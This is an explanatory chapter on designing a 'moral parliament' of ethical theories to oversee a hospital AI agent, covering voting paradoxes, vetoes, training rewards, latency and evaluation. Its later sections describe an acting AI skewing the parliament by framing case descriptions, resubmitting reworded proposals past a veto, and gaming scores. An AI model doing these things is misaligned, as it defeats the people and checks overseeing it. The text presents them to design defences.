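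Suppose A, B and C are policies on hospital visits, and the agent only compares the current policy with one proposed replacement at a time. It starts with A, then replaces A with C, C with B, and B with A. The hospital ends up with its original policy after retraining its staff three times, and all three theories rank this below keeping A throughout. Bargaining within each vote doesn't help, because with only two options there is no compromise to choose.

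The agent could instead hold a knockout, with a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the third. But the option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the policy.

### Three popular decisions that leave everyone worse off

A series of votes can also be self-defeating without cycling. Suppose utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics have equal seats, and three proposals come up one at a time, with scores assumed for illustration.

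| Proposal | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share named records for tracing without asking | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Delay treatment until patients have signed a form for every step | −3 | +1 | +1 |
| Send all test results by automated message | +1 | +1 | −3 |
| **Total if all three pass** | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total if none pass** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each proposal passes by two theories to one, but every theory ends at −1. Rejecting all three would have left each at 0. We can see the mistake without an exchange rate between theories, because we compare each theory's totals only on its own scale. MEC would reject every proposal, but only if a point means the same for all three theories.

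A stricter voting rule doesn't solve the problem. Requiring unanimity would block these proposals, but it would also block proposals that benefit every theory when passed together. For example, if three proposals each give +3 to two theories and −1 to the third, and a different theory loses each time, passing all three would leave every theory at +5.

Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, prove a general version of this. Even when a voter's opinion of one proposal doesn't depend on what happens to the others, no rule that treats all voters alike and decides proposals separately can guarantee a Pareto optimal result, meaning one where nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The only exception is an odd number of voters deciding exactly two proposals, where majority voting works. Benoît and Kornhauser (2010), in *Only a dictatorship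 is efficient*, similarly find that elections that fill an assembly seat by seat are efficient only under extreme conditions.

### Deciding everything at once

Bundling the three proposals into one decision lets the delegates see that passing all three is worse for every one of them than passing none. But if they choose between combinations by majority vote, the results can still form a cycle in which each combination loses to another.

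| What passes | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Records | +1 | −3 | +1 |
| Records and messages | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| All three | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Each row beats the row above it by two theories to one, and then "nothing" beats "all three" unanimously.

A bundle therefore also needs a bargaining rule. The procedure suggested for the hospital, which looks for options that every theory prefers to a lottery, works here. If a randomly chosen delegate picked the whole combination, each theory's expected score would be (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. Rejecting everything is the only combination that all three theories prefer to this lottery. Without bundling, the same procedure would pass all three proposals, because it falls back on an ordinary vote when it finds no compromise.

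Bundling also lets delegates concede on decisions that matter little under their theory, as in Jenny's choices about killing and donating. According to Newberry and Ord, the problem shrinks as a parliament bundles more decisions, and disappears if one decision covers everything.

But such a decision would be far too complex to make. Three yes-or-no proposals have 8 combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Twenty requests that each have three options, as the outbreak request does, have about 3.5 billion. The agent also can't list the requests it will receive next month.

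Smaller bundles are manageable, but someone has to choose what goes into them. *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023) warns that a bundle can pass measures that a majority opposes. Suppose five theories have equal seats. One supports proposals 1 and 2, another supports 2 and 3, another supports 1 and 3, and the other two support none. Each proposal would lose by three to two on its own. If every proposal matters equally, a package of all three wins by three to two, because three theories support two of its three proposals. The builder should decide in advance which decisions belong together, such as all those about one outbreak, and let the delegates consider every combination instead of voting on a single package.

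### Beckstead's trilemma

Newberry and Ord argue that avoiding fanaticism almost necessarily means accepting intransitivity. They rely on a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead, which *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) illustrates with a story. You are about to die, but you have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap makes the prize ten times larger and its probability only 0.1% lower. After 50,000 swaps, you die that night, because your chance of getting any extra life was less than one in 10²¹.

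Any way of ranking such gambles must have at least one of three flaws:

- **Timidity:** it sometimes rejects an arbitrarily large increase in the prize to avoid a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Recklessness:** it gives up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize.
- **Intransitivity:** it can rank each ticket above the one before without ranking the last ticket above the first.

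If you avoid timidity, there is always another swap worth making, until the probability is as small as you like. If your preferences are also transitive, you must prefer the last ticket to the first, which is recklessness. Recklessness is close to what the literature on moral uncertainty calls fanaticism. Timidity also has strange consequences. For example, events in remote parts of the universe that we can't influence may affect which act is best.

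The result shows that a parliament must have intransitive preferences if its choices between such gambles are neither reckless nor timid. A timid parliament can still have transitive preferences. Suppose the hospital scores every option from 0 to 1, keeps the scale fixed across all its decisions, and chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted total. Its preferences are then transitive, and a theory with a credence of 0.001 can never change a total by more than 0.001. But if an outcome already scores 0.99, the scale has almost no room for one a thousand times better. That may be acceptable for patient records but not for decisions that could affect millions of people.

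The trilemma also doesn't explain the circle in Newberry and Ord's example, which involves no gambles or enormous stakes. That circle comes from majority voting, and a builder can break it without giving more power to theories with tiny credences.

Beckstead and Thomas also apply their argument to uncertainty about which theory of value is true. If your overall preferences follow expected utility theory, as each theory's do, and you always prefer an option that is better on some theories and worse on none, then any credence in a reckless theory makes you reckless. This is because your overall utility must be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, and if one of them has no upper limit, neither does the sum. A parliament can avoid this conclusion only by violating one of the two conditions. Separate majority votes can violate both, since their results can form a cycle and can together produce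 an outcome that is worse on every theory than another available outcome.

### Policies voted in advance

An agent can't put all its future decisions into one bundle, but it can let the parliament vote on rules for common types of case. For example, the trade that protects the records in mild outbreaks and releases them in severe ones could become a rule. Such a rule works as a small bundle, gives similar requests the same answer, and saves time when a request arrives.

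However, delegates setting a policy have less information than they would in an actual case, and the policy may handle unforeseen cases badly. Policies can also defeat one another, as the three hospital proposals did, if the parliament votes on them separately, so delegates should negotiate related policies together.

To find bad policies, the system could have the delegates decide afresh a random 2% of the cases it decided by policy. If their decisions increasingly differ from the policy's, the policy needs revision. Another warning sign is a growing number of requests that fit no policy, or that fit two policies with opposite results.

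### Vote credits carried forward

Nash voting is one system of vote credits. Suppose each theory has five votes to spend on the three hospital proposals. If each casts one vote for each proposal it likes and three against the one it dislikes, every proposal fails by three votes to two, and all three theories end at 0.

But this outcome isn't stable. The utilitarians could spend 2.1 votes against delaying treatment and 2.1 votes for sharing the records. Delaying treatment would still fail, but sharing the records would now pass by 3.1 to 3. The utilitarians would end at +1 and the deontologists at −3. The other groups would then have reason to change their votes too.

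*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* also warns, though its experiments didn't test this, that a theory's delegate might deliberately create situations in which its rivals have a lot at stake, so that they use up their votes. In the experiments, a delegate that ran out of votes had no say for the rest of a short episode. A hospital's agent has no natural end point, so the builder has to choose when to refill the vote budgets, and the delegates may plan around that date.

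*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) studies rules that need only a list of the options each voter approves, and names the moral parliament as a possible use. Under one rule, Sequential Phragmén, each decision adds one unit of "load", which the supporters of the winning option share so that they all end up with the same total load. The winning option is the one that makes this total smallest. Voters who have often won carry more load, so it is harder for them to win again. If a theory has 40% of the seats and its delegates always vote alike, it gets its way in at least 40% of decisions, rounded down to a whole number.

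Two other rules in the paper offer some stronger guarantees, but they require information in advance: the number of decisions for one, and all the votes for the other. That makes Sequential Phragmén the most practical for an agent that doesn't know what is coming.

Chandak and colleagues tested their rules on the Moral Machine data by training a separate model on each country's answers and having the models vote on new dilemmas. When the models didn't closely agree, the outcomes were much fairer across countries than the choices of a single model trained on all countries' answers. This is encouraging, although the voters represented countries rather than moral theories.

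Fair shares don't prevent self-defeat, however. Sequential Phragmén passes all three hospital proposals because it counts approvals and ignores the strength of objections. As a result, each theory ends with a total of −1, even though it favors two of the three decisions.

Credits can also make the hospital treat identical cases differently. If the same outbreak request arrives five times and each side approves only its favourite option, Sequential Phragmén releases the names three times and withholds everything twice. The hospital would find this as hard to explain to a patient as a lottery. Credits, like Plant's version of bargaining, are better suited to dividing a budget.

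This failure would appear in the logs as identical requests that had different outcomes when only the theories' vote balances had changed. The builder should also look for a theory that has no votes left when a serious case arrives, and for one that keeps making proposals its rivals must use many votes to defeat.

### A record of precedents

Courts stay consistent partly by following earlier decisions, and a parliament could do the same. Before each vote, the system would show the delegates past decisions in similar cases, and they would have to follow those decisions or name a relevant difference.

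This can break the circle. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, a program can detect that a win for C over A would complete a circle. Unless the delegates identify something that has changed, A is chosen over C. But the result depends on the order of the votes. If the earlier votes had been B against C and C against A, B would be chosen over A. An early mistake could also influence hundreds of later cases.

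A builder who uses Bostrom's trick should leave vote counts out of the record, since they would reveal that the lottery is fake.

If the delegates find a difference between almost every new case and the precedents, the precedents have little effect, and the logs will contain far more exceptions than cases that followed the record. Following a bad precedent is harder to spot because the parliament looks consistent. The builder can test for this by running some cases again without the record. If the delegates usually decide differently, an old decision is probably overriding their current judgement.

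### Reviews at intervals

Newberry and Ord leave open when a parliament should repeal its policies. One approach is to review them regularly. The system keeps a running total of each theory's scores and compares it with an estimate of what that theory would have scored under a simple alternative, such as rejecting every proposal. If every theory's total is below its estimate, the series of decisions has been self-defeating.

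In the three-proposal case, virtue ethics is at +2 and the other theories are at −2 after the first two votes. This check would flag a problem only after the third, when the hospital has already shared the names and can't take them back. Reviews are therefore more useful for policies than for irreversible acts, which the parliament should consider together with related decisions before the agent carries out any of them.

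Frequent reviews can also restart the circle, if C replaces A at one review, B replaces C at the next, and A replaces B at the third. Requiring more than two thirds of the votes to repeal a policy would prevent this in Newberry and Ord's example, where every majority is exactly two thirds. But that rule would also let a third of the delegates protect a bad policy, and it would not always stop a circle of four options, which can have majorities of three quarters.

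The logs suggest a circle if the parliament repeals a policy and later readopts it when neither the facts nor the credences have changed. Each entry should include the credences at the time, because a decision that changes after the builder updates them may still be consistent.

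## Passing the decision to the acting AI in time

Once the parliament has chosen an option, the acting AI has to carry it out before the situation changes. A builder can connect the parliament to the acting AI in four ways, which differ in when the delegates do their work and how much they leave to the AI.

| Link | When the delegates work | Delay before an action | What the acting AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
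| Direct instruction | When a case arises | The whole deliberation | How to carry out the instruction |
| Veto | When the acting AI proposes something | One round of scoring | What to propose |
| Reward during training | Before deployment | None | Everything, using what it learned |
| Policy learned from past votes | Before deployment | Almost none | How to describe the case |

The textbook's outline uses a direct instruction. For a moral parliament, the instruction and the veto are still only proposals, while researchers have tried versions of the other two methods in simplified settings.

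### Instructions and vetoes

With a direct instruction, the acting AI describes the case and the parliament tells it what to do. The delegates can add options that the acting AI never considered, such as texting the patients for consent, but the acting AI has to wait until the whole negotiation is finished.

With a veto, the acting AI proposes an action and the delegates only score it. The automated parliament Hendrycks and Mazeika describe could work this way, since its sub-agents submit decisions they have already made. Ouwerx and colleagues suggest that a parliament could also learn the law and its exceptions. It would then let a language model advise an ambulance driver carrying wounded patients to break the speed limit, but not a commuter late for work.

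Ordinary reinforcement learning has a kind of veto called shielding, which Dubey and colleagues list among existing safety methods. A shield prevents an agent from taking unsafe actions while it is learning. But someone has to define "unsafe" first, and the delegates of a moral parliament may disagree about the definition.

A veto can leave the choice to the acting AI. Suppose the parliament blocks any action with a credence-weighted score below 0.5. In the outbreak case, this rules out withholding everything, which scores 0.40, but allows both the named records at 0.60 and the ward counts at 0.57. The hospital then does whichever the acting AI proposes first. If instead any single theory can block an action that it scores below 0.3, only the ward counts are allowed. That rule works well here, but it would block every option in a case with no decent compromise.

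Repeated attempts also weaken a veto. If the scoring wrongly passes 5% of bad proposals and the errors are independent, an agent that submits 20 reworded versions of a bad proposal has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The builder should limit the number of proposals in each case and switch to a full deliberation when the limit is reached.

### A reward during training

AMULED, the system that Dubey and colleagues used to train the milk-fetching robot, uses moral judgements as a reward:

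1. The agent learns its ordinary task, such as reaching the milk, with no moral feedback.
2. A program describes a situation in words. GPT-4o-mini judges it separately as a consequentialist, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist (who gives most weight to relationships) and an advocate of social justice. For each theory, it gives every possible action a probability, which shows how strongly the theory favours that action.
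3. The program fuses the five sets of probabilities into one.
4. The agent trains again, with a reward for each action of

fused probability − λ × distance from its original behaviour

The constant λ controls how strongly training discourages the agent from drifting from its first task. After training, the agent acts without consulting the language model, so it doesn't have to wait for an answer.

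In the milk task, AMULED learned to comfort crying babies and avoid sleeping ones almost perfectly, but a simple handwritten reward of +1 for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one did better. AMULED was more useful in the driving simulation, where good rewards are harder to write. A handwritten reward of 400 for each rescued grandmother and 20 for staying in lane produced a car that rescued many grandmothers but changed lanes constantly and hit other cars. AMULED rescued fewer grandmothers but balanced the goals better, although it had more collisions than the car with no moral training.

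AMULED also did better than training on simulated human feedback, but that feedback came from programs following ethical rules. Dubey and colleagues did not ask people whether they approved of the agents' behaviour, and left that for later work.

The fusion step is the weak point for a parliament. Dubey and colleagues borrowed it from engineering, where it combines readings from several sensors and gives less weight to a sensor that disagrees with the rest. Suppose four theories give action X a probability of 0.8 and action Y 0.2, and a fifth gives the reverse. With equal weights, the fifth theory would have 20% of the weight and X would average 0.68. Under AMULED's formulas, the fifth theory's weight falls to about 6%. The method then combines five copies of the weighted average, which here means raising each probability to the fifth power and rescaling. X ends up with 0.997 and Y 0.003.

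A moral theory that disagrees with four others may be right, whereas a thermometer that disagrees with four others is probably broken. A theory's seats are supposed to depend on its credence, not on how many theories agree with it. A credence-weighted average would keep each theory's influence in line with its seats, but it might make the training less effective, since a plain average did worse than the fusion method on most of the moral goals in the experiments.

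Dubey and colleagues recommend AMULED for routine, low-stakes work, such as that of a kitchen robot, and as a complement to human oversight. A hospital could use the same approach to give its agent better habits. It would still need another way to pass decisions to the agent in serious cases, because a reward given months earlier can't reflect a fact that comes up today, and it leaves no transcript of why the agent acted as it did.

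### A policy learned from past votes

A parliament can also vote on many cases in advance and train a fast model to predict its decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example, built in four steps from people's answers to the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars. A car whose brakes have failed has a split second to decide, so it can't consult millions of voters.

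The first was to collect 18,254,285 choices between two outcomes from 1,303,778 people. The second was to fit a separate model to each person. It describes an outcome by 23 features, such as the number of people who would die and whether they were crossing legally, and gives each feature a weight. The probability that the person prefers outcome X to outcome Z is then

Φ(weights · (X − Z))

where Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two outcomes score the same, the probability is 50%, and if X scores one point more, it is 84%.

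The third step was to average all 1.3 million sets of weights into one. In the fourth step, when a dilemma arises, the car scores each option with the average weights and chooses the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues intend this only for cases where the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

They tested how much the averaging loses by comparing its choices with a vote among the individual models. The two matched in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. But this doesn't show that the individual models represent people well. Each person had made only about 14 choices. In a simulation with artificial voters, models picked the right winner 84.3% of the time when trained on 30 choices per voter, and 92.4% when trained on 100.

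Noothigattu and colleagues also prove that, with their averaged model, the highest-scoring option wins or ties for first under almost any common voting rule. The choice of rule can matter a lot, as the outbreak case shows, but it matters little here because averaging removes the disagreement between groups. It replaces utilitarians and deontologists with a single population whose members differ only by random noise.

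A fast model trained on the delegates' separate preferences would work much like MEC, so it could discard a compromise the delegates had negotiated, such as the ward counts. A builder should therefore train the model on the parliament's final decisions instead.

A learned policy also can't use facts that its features leave out. The Moral Machine's features don't include probabilities or degrees of harm, which Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Similarly, a hospital's policy might have no feature for a signed research form. The fast model should handle only requests that closely resemble its training cases and send the rest to the full parliament.

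### How long a deliberation takes

Ouwerx and colleagues say that an automated parliament could evaluate an AI's output almost instantaneously, but they give no timings. We can estimate the delay by counting the steps in Simultaneous Modification. With n delegates, one full round needs

- n calls to a model to write the drafts
- n × (n − 1) calls for every delegate to edit every other delegate's draft
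- n × n calls for every delegate to score every finished draft.

This adds up to 2n² calls. Many can run at the same time, but each edit has to wait for the previous one, so there are n + 1 stages in a row: one for drafting, n − 1 for editing and one for scoring. The times below assume 3 seconds per stage.

| | Calls | Stages | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full round, 3 delegates | 18 | 4 | 12 seconds |
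| Full round, 10 delegates | 200 | 11 | 33 seconds |
| Scoring one proposed action, 3 delegates | 3 | 1 | 3 seconds |
| Scoring one proposed action, 10 delegates | 10 | 1 | 3 seconds |

The "almost instantaneous" claim is therefore more accurate for a veto than for a full round. Adding delegates raises the cost faster than the delay. If each call costs one cent, a full round costs 18 cents with three delegates and $2 with ten.

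Three seconds per stage is also optimistic for a model that reasons at length. A model that writes 50 tokens (word fragments) a second produces 150 in that time. If each call needs 3,000 tokens of reasoning, a stage takes a minute, and the full rounds take 4 and 11 minutes.

A slow call delays the whole stage, which has to wait for its slowest call. Suppose 5% of calls take 10 seconds instead of 3. With ten delegates, each drafting or editing stage has a 40% chance of including a slow call, and the scoring stage, which has 100 calls, almost certainly includes one. The average run time roughly doubles, from 33 to 68 seconds. With three delegates, it rises from 12 to about 18 seconds. A builder should measure the slowest runs as well as the average.

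Whether these delays matter depends on how fast the agent works. The outbreak request allows an hour, so even an 11-minute delay is acceptable. A car with failed brakes can't wait 3 seconds. Most software agents fall between the two. Suppose an agent takes one step every 5 seconds and needs 200 steps to finish a task, which takes about 17 minutes. Consulting three delegates before every step would add 40 minutes, and consulting ten would add 110. If only two steps raise a moral question, consulting the delegates on just those steps would add 24 or 66 seconds.

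### When to convene

The parliament should therefore meet only when needed, and something has to recognise those cases. Hendrycks and Mazeika put this first in their list of what an ethical AI system should be able to do: detect that a moral principle applies, work out how to apply it, choose and carry out an action, and check whether the action succeeded.

The most reliable trigger is a fixed list of actions that an ordinary program can recognise, such as sending personal data outside the hospital or deleting a record. The program holds the action until the parliament has decided. This works even if the acting AI detects nothing morally important in the request. A separate model can check for cases the list misses, including requests unlike any the hospital has handled before. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that when a detector finds something unusual, the system could send the case for human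 review or switch to a cautious fallback.

Convening the parliament too often is better than convening it too rarely. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 requests a year need the parliament, and the trigger catches 95 of them but also flags 5% of the other 9,900. The parliament then meets 590 times, and only 16% of those meetings are necessary. If a meeting of ten delegates takes 33 seconds, all 590 take about five and a half hours over the year and cost $1,180 at one cent per call. The five cases the trigger misses are probably a bigger problem than that time and expense.

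### What the acting AI does while it waits

Doing nothing until the decision arrives can favour one side, although it would be the usual advice. In the outbreak case, silence amounts to option B. The delay also makes the other options less useful, since names that arrive after the infection has spread prevent fewer cases.

The agent can still do useful work that leaves every option open. It can call the health authority to check that the request is genuine, and calculate the ward counts without sending them. It shouldn't prepare a file of the named records, because copying them already exposes them to more people and systems.

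Sometimes an AI can't safely wait for the parliament's decision. A car can't pause in the middle of a skid, and an agent halfway through moving a database may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. For such tasks, the parliament should approve a plan before the agent starts, including the points at which the agent can safely stop.

### When to ask a person

Several safeguards already described leave the decision to a person, for example when the result depends on a dispute among deontologists. A person should also decide when the delegates can't verify a fact that would change the result, or when an action is irreversible and the vote is close.

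The parliament works quickly, which leaves time for a person to decide. If a request arrives at 14:00 with a deadline of 15:00 and the delegates finish by 14:01, the duty manager can have until 14:40 to decide, leaving the agent 20 minutes to carry out the decision. The manager should receive the options, each theory's scores and the disputed fact on one page, because there won't be time to read 200 model outputs during an outbreak.

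The duty manager may not answer, so the hospital should choose a fallback in advance for each type of request. For outbreaks, the fallback might be to send the ward counts, because sending nothing would again amount to option B.

Too many referrals would make the human check useless. Hendrycks and Mazeika list alarm fatigue among the risks of operating an AI system, and a manager who gets several requests a day may start approving them unread. If a tenth of the 590 meetings lead to a referral, the manager gets about one a week, which seems manageable.

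### Writing the instruction

Suppose the parliament decides to share the ward counts. The instruction "Share the counts by ward" doesn't specify the period, the recipient or what to do with a ward that has only one patient. The following instruction is an untested example.

> Action: Send the infection-tracing team at the health authority the number of confirmed cases on each ward for each of the past 14 days.<br>
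> Limits: Do not include names, dates of birth, record numbers or notes. If a ward has between one and four cases on a day, write "fewer than five". Send one message, to the address in the hospital's own directory.<br>
> Conditions: Before sending, call the number in the directory and confirm that the team made this request. Stop and report back if the team did not make it, asks for anything else, or says the counts are no longer useful.<br>
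> Expiry: This instruction ends at 15:00 today. If you have not sent the message by then, call the duty manager instead of sending it.<br>
> Reason: The counts help to trace the infection without identifying patients. If anything here is unclear, ask rather than choosing the reading that gives the team more data.

The rule about small numbers protects patients whom staff could identify from a count of one, but it also makes the counts less useful. If most wards have fewer than five cases, the utilitarians' score could fall from 0.65 to below the 0.60 they expect from the lottery, which would end the compromise. The delegates should therefore score the complete instruction, including its limits, not just its title.

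Limits are safer when software enforces them. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access it needs for its task. For this instruction, the hospital could give the acting AI a tool that returns ward counts but block its access to the records behind them, so that it couldn't send the names even if it misread the instruction.

### Instructions that are vague or out of date

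When an instruction is vague, the acting AI fills the gaps with its own judgement, and the parliament no longer controls that part of the decision. To catch this, the builder can have the acting AI write out the exact steps it plans to take, and have the delegates score the plan before it acts. This lets the delegates veto the plan and adds about 3 seconds of delay. If the plan scores much lower than the option the delegates chose, the instruction didn't convey what they meant.

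An instruction can also be too detailed to follow exactly. The one above asks for daily counts, but the hospital's system might store only weekly totals. Sending the weekly totals is probably sensible, but opening individual records to work out daily figures may break the limits. An agent that can't follow an instruction exactly should report this and wait.

An instruction can also go out of date. Suppose the relevant facts change on average once every ten hours. The chance of a change is about 0.1% during a 33-second deliberation, but almost 10% over an hour. Most of the risk here comes from waiting for people or for a scheduled time. The agent should check the facts again just before it acts.

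The acting AI can't check everything, so the delegates should name the facts their decision depends on. The builder can ask each delegate which single change would make it prefer another option. The utilitarians might name a sudden rise in deaths, and the deontologists might name a court order or new consent from the patients. These facts become conditions of the instruction, and if one of them changes, the instruction lapses and the parliament meets again. If facts change faster than the delegates can decide, the parliament could keep restarting without ever reaching a decision, so after two restarts the case should go to a person.

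### When the acting AI sets the agenda

The parliament has only the information it is given. If the acting AI writes the case description and lists the options, it can determine the result without voting.

AMULED shows how much a description can leave out. Its program gives the language model the locations of the nearest crying baby and the nearest sleeping baby, but no information about the other nine. A move that looks harmless might therefore lead towards three more sleeping babies. The designers limited the description to keep the task simple, but an acting AI also chooses which facts to include whenever it summarises a forty-page file.

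The list of options also matters, even when the missing options would have lost. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example using the Borda count with two equally large groups of voters.

| Option | Rank in first group | Rank in second group | Points with all five options | Points without *u* and *v* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| *y* | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| *u* | 2 | 4 | 4 | not listed |
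| *w* | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| *v* | 3 | 5 | 2 | not listed |

With all five options, *x* wins. If the list leaves out *u* and *v*, *y* wins, although no voter has changed their mind. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the Borda count is applied to their averaged model, because each option's score is independent of the others. Adding or removing losing options therefore doesn't change what a learned policy of this kind chooses, but a false description of an option still can.

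The hospital's compromise is even easier to upset. If the acting AI doesn't mention that it can count cases by ward, the delegates may only get to choose between the named records and withholding everything, and the named records win by 60 to 40. The AI could also list the ward counts but add that they are a day old. If this lowers the counts' utilitarian score from 0.65 to 0.59, the utilitarians no longer prefer them to the lottery. Under the procedure proposed for the hospital, the parliament then falls back on a vote, and the named records win again.

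An AI that wanted to escape oversight could exploit this deliberately, but careless summaries could cause the same problem. Hendrycks and Mazeika also list separation of duties as a design principle, meaning that no single agent can control a system alone. Here, a separate model, preferably from another developer, would read the original request and files and write the description. The acting AI could add facts and options but not remove any. The delegates should also be able to open the files themselves, which adds some delay but lets the deontologist find a consent form that both models missed.

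To measure the problem, the builder can rerun 100 past cases with descriptions that the acting AI did not help write. Suppose the decision changes in eight of them. The builder then asks the acting AI what it would have done in each of the eight without the parliament. If the original decision matched the acting AI's preference in seven of them, its descriptions were probably tilting the votes, because if each match were a coin toss, seven or more would occur only about 4% of the time.

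## Testing whether the parliament does better than simpler designs

A moral parliament costs more than a single model, takes longer to decide and has more parts that can fail, so a builder needs evidence that it makes better decisions. So far there is almost none. Hendrycks and Mazeika's automated parliament is still untested, and they write in the same paper that untested proposals have fairly low expected value because plausible ideas are so common in the field.

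### The claimed benefits and their evidence

Hendrycks and Mazeika expect a parliament to account for more moral considerations than a single theory would, to be harder to game, and to restrain a rogue AI agent faster than a person could. Ouwerx and colleagues make the same three claims and add that a parliament is cheaper than a panel of people, and that separate scores for each theory are easier to inspect than one overall score. *What is moral uncertainty?*, a set of review questions for the textbook, adds that a parliament could adapt to changing values and would encourage compromise rather than fanaticism.

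A parliament almost by definition covers a broader range of considerations than an AI that follows one theory. But a general-purpose language model can already draw on several theories, and Zhu and Lazar found that single models could list most of the considerations that philosophers thought relevant. Nobody has shown that separate delegates produce considerations that a single model would leave out if asked for such a list.

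Gaming a score means raising it without doing what its designers wanted. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks describes an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game for points. It circled, hitting the same three targets, and never finished the course. Ouwerx and colleagues argue that an AI would find it much harder to game several independent theories at once.

That depends on how the parliament combines the scores. In the outbreak case, MEC gives the named records 0.60 and the ward counts 0.57. A misleading sentence that raised the utilitarian evaluator's score for the ward counts from 0.65 to just above 0.70 would change the winner, even if the deontological evaluator's scores stayed the same. If both evaluators run on the same model, a misleading sentence that raises one's score may well raise the other's. Neither paper tests the claim against an AI that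 is trying to manipulate the scores.

The claims about speed and cost compare a parliament with people. A parliament that takes between 12 seconds and a few minutes is faster than a committee, but a single model is faster and cheaper still. Speed and cost are therefore reasons to use AI for moral checks, but not reasons to choose a parliament over other AI designs.

The claim that a parliament is more adaptable is more promising. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) recommends building AI systems that respond to changing moral views, but warns that letting their goals drift unintentionally would be a serious mistake. A parliament fits this fairly well, because the builder can change the seats openly without retraining anything. But a builder can also edit the credences in a single model's prompt, and no experiment has compared the two approaches.

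Hendrycks writes that a parliament "does not guarantee that AIs would be beneficial for us", though he thinks it would probably make catastrophe less likely. He recommends it as one of several imperfect safeguards, like masks, vaccines and social distancing in a pandemic, which each fail sometimes but work better together. This position is reasonable, but it makes the parliament's value harder to test, because a safeguard can be worth having even if it often fails. The builder still has to show that the parliament catches failures the other safeguards miss.

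### What the 2023 experiment measured

The only experiment that Ouwerx and colleagues ran tested how well language models score answers. This is the experiment in which Claude, Bard and ChatGPT learned from 40 scored examples and then scored 20 new answers, each for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The researchers compared the results with people's scores using

loss = sum over the 3 theories and 20 answers of (model's score − people's score)²

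A lower loss is better. As a baseline, they tested the same chatbots without examples. They describe this baseline as giving one value for all three theories. The last row of the table shows the baseline recalculated from the scores in their appendix.

| | Claude | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Parliament", with 40 examples | 2.98 | 3.39 | 3.78 |
| Baseline, as reported | 4.60 | 12.23 | 10.6 |
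| Reduction, as reported | 35.2% | 72.3% | 64.3% |
| Baseline, recalculated | 5.00 | 12.18 | 5.28 |

The three reported reductions average 57.3%, as the paper's abstract states. With the recalculated baselines, the average is 47%. Most of the change comes from ChatGPT, whose reported baseline loss is twice the loss calculated from its printed scores. More fundamentally, the text describes a baseline with one value per answer, but the appendix prints three different scores for most answers, so it isn't clear what the baseline models were asked to do.

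If they did give one number, the comparison was unfair, because one number can't match different scores for each theory. People scored the answer that nobody should harvest prisoners' organs at 0.9 for deontology, 0 for utilitarianism and 0.7 for virtue ethics. The best single number is the average, 0.53, and even that adds 0.45 to the loss. A scorer that gave the best single number for every answer would have a total loss of 2.77.

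Surprisingly, that loss of 2.77 is lower than the loss of any of the three "parliaments". No real scorer could count on reaching it, because it would have to know the average of people's scores for every answer. But it shows that the baselines did worse mainly because their scores were poor, and much less because they could give only one number. The results of two very crude scorers support the same conclusion.

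| Scorer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best possible single number for each answer | 2.77 |
| Claude with examples | 2.98 |
| Bard with examples | 3.39 |
| 0.8 for everything | 3.66 |
| ChatGPT with examples | 3.78 |
| Each theory's average from the 40 examples, whatever the answer | 3.86 |

Scoring everything 0.8 beats ChatGPT, although one would have to see the test answers to know that 0.8 was a good choice. The scorer in the last row does almost as well as ChatGPT using only the 40 examples, without using the new answers at all.

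The examples probably helped mostly by explaining the task. Ten of the 20 test answers begin with "No", and they account for 85% of Bard's recalculated baseline loss. Bard scored the answer that one should not lie on a résumé at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. Those would be sensible scores for lying on a résumé, so Bard seems to have scored the act in the question instead of the answer. Forty worked examples would correct that mistake with or without a parliament.

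The experiment also had no delegates to negotiate, edit a draft or vote. Ouwerx and colleagues describe one chatbot filling in the scores for all three theories, so the "parliament" was already a single model considering several theories. And since several of the human scores misrepresent the theories, a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean a better understanding of them. The experiment supports only the much more modest claim that examples help a model imitate the people who wrote them.

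### A parliament that resists bad arguments

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, give a separate reason to build a parliament: it might stop an argument from changing what a powerful AI values. They focus on arguments meant to undermine moral beliefs by explaining where those beliefs came from. Suppose you learn that you believe baobab trees are native to Australia because someone gave you a pill that causes that belief. Your belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to an evolutionary debunking argument, we hold our moral beliefs because they helped our ancestors reproduce, which is likewise no evidence that they are true.

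An AI that accepted such an argument could drop a value its designers were relying on, even if the argument was unsound. Training it to respond well is difficult, because an AI that learns to reject favouritism towards its makers' species as a product of tribalism might also reject special concern for friends and family for the same reason. Dale and Saad think the AI should err towards changing too little, since people can correct an outdated value later but can't undo a catastrophe.

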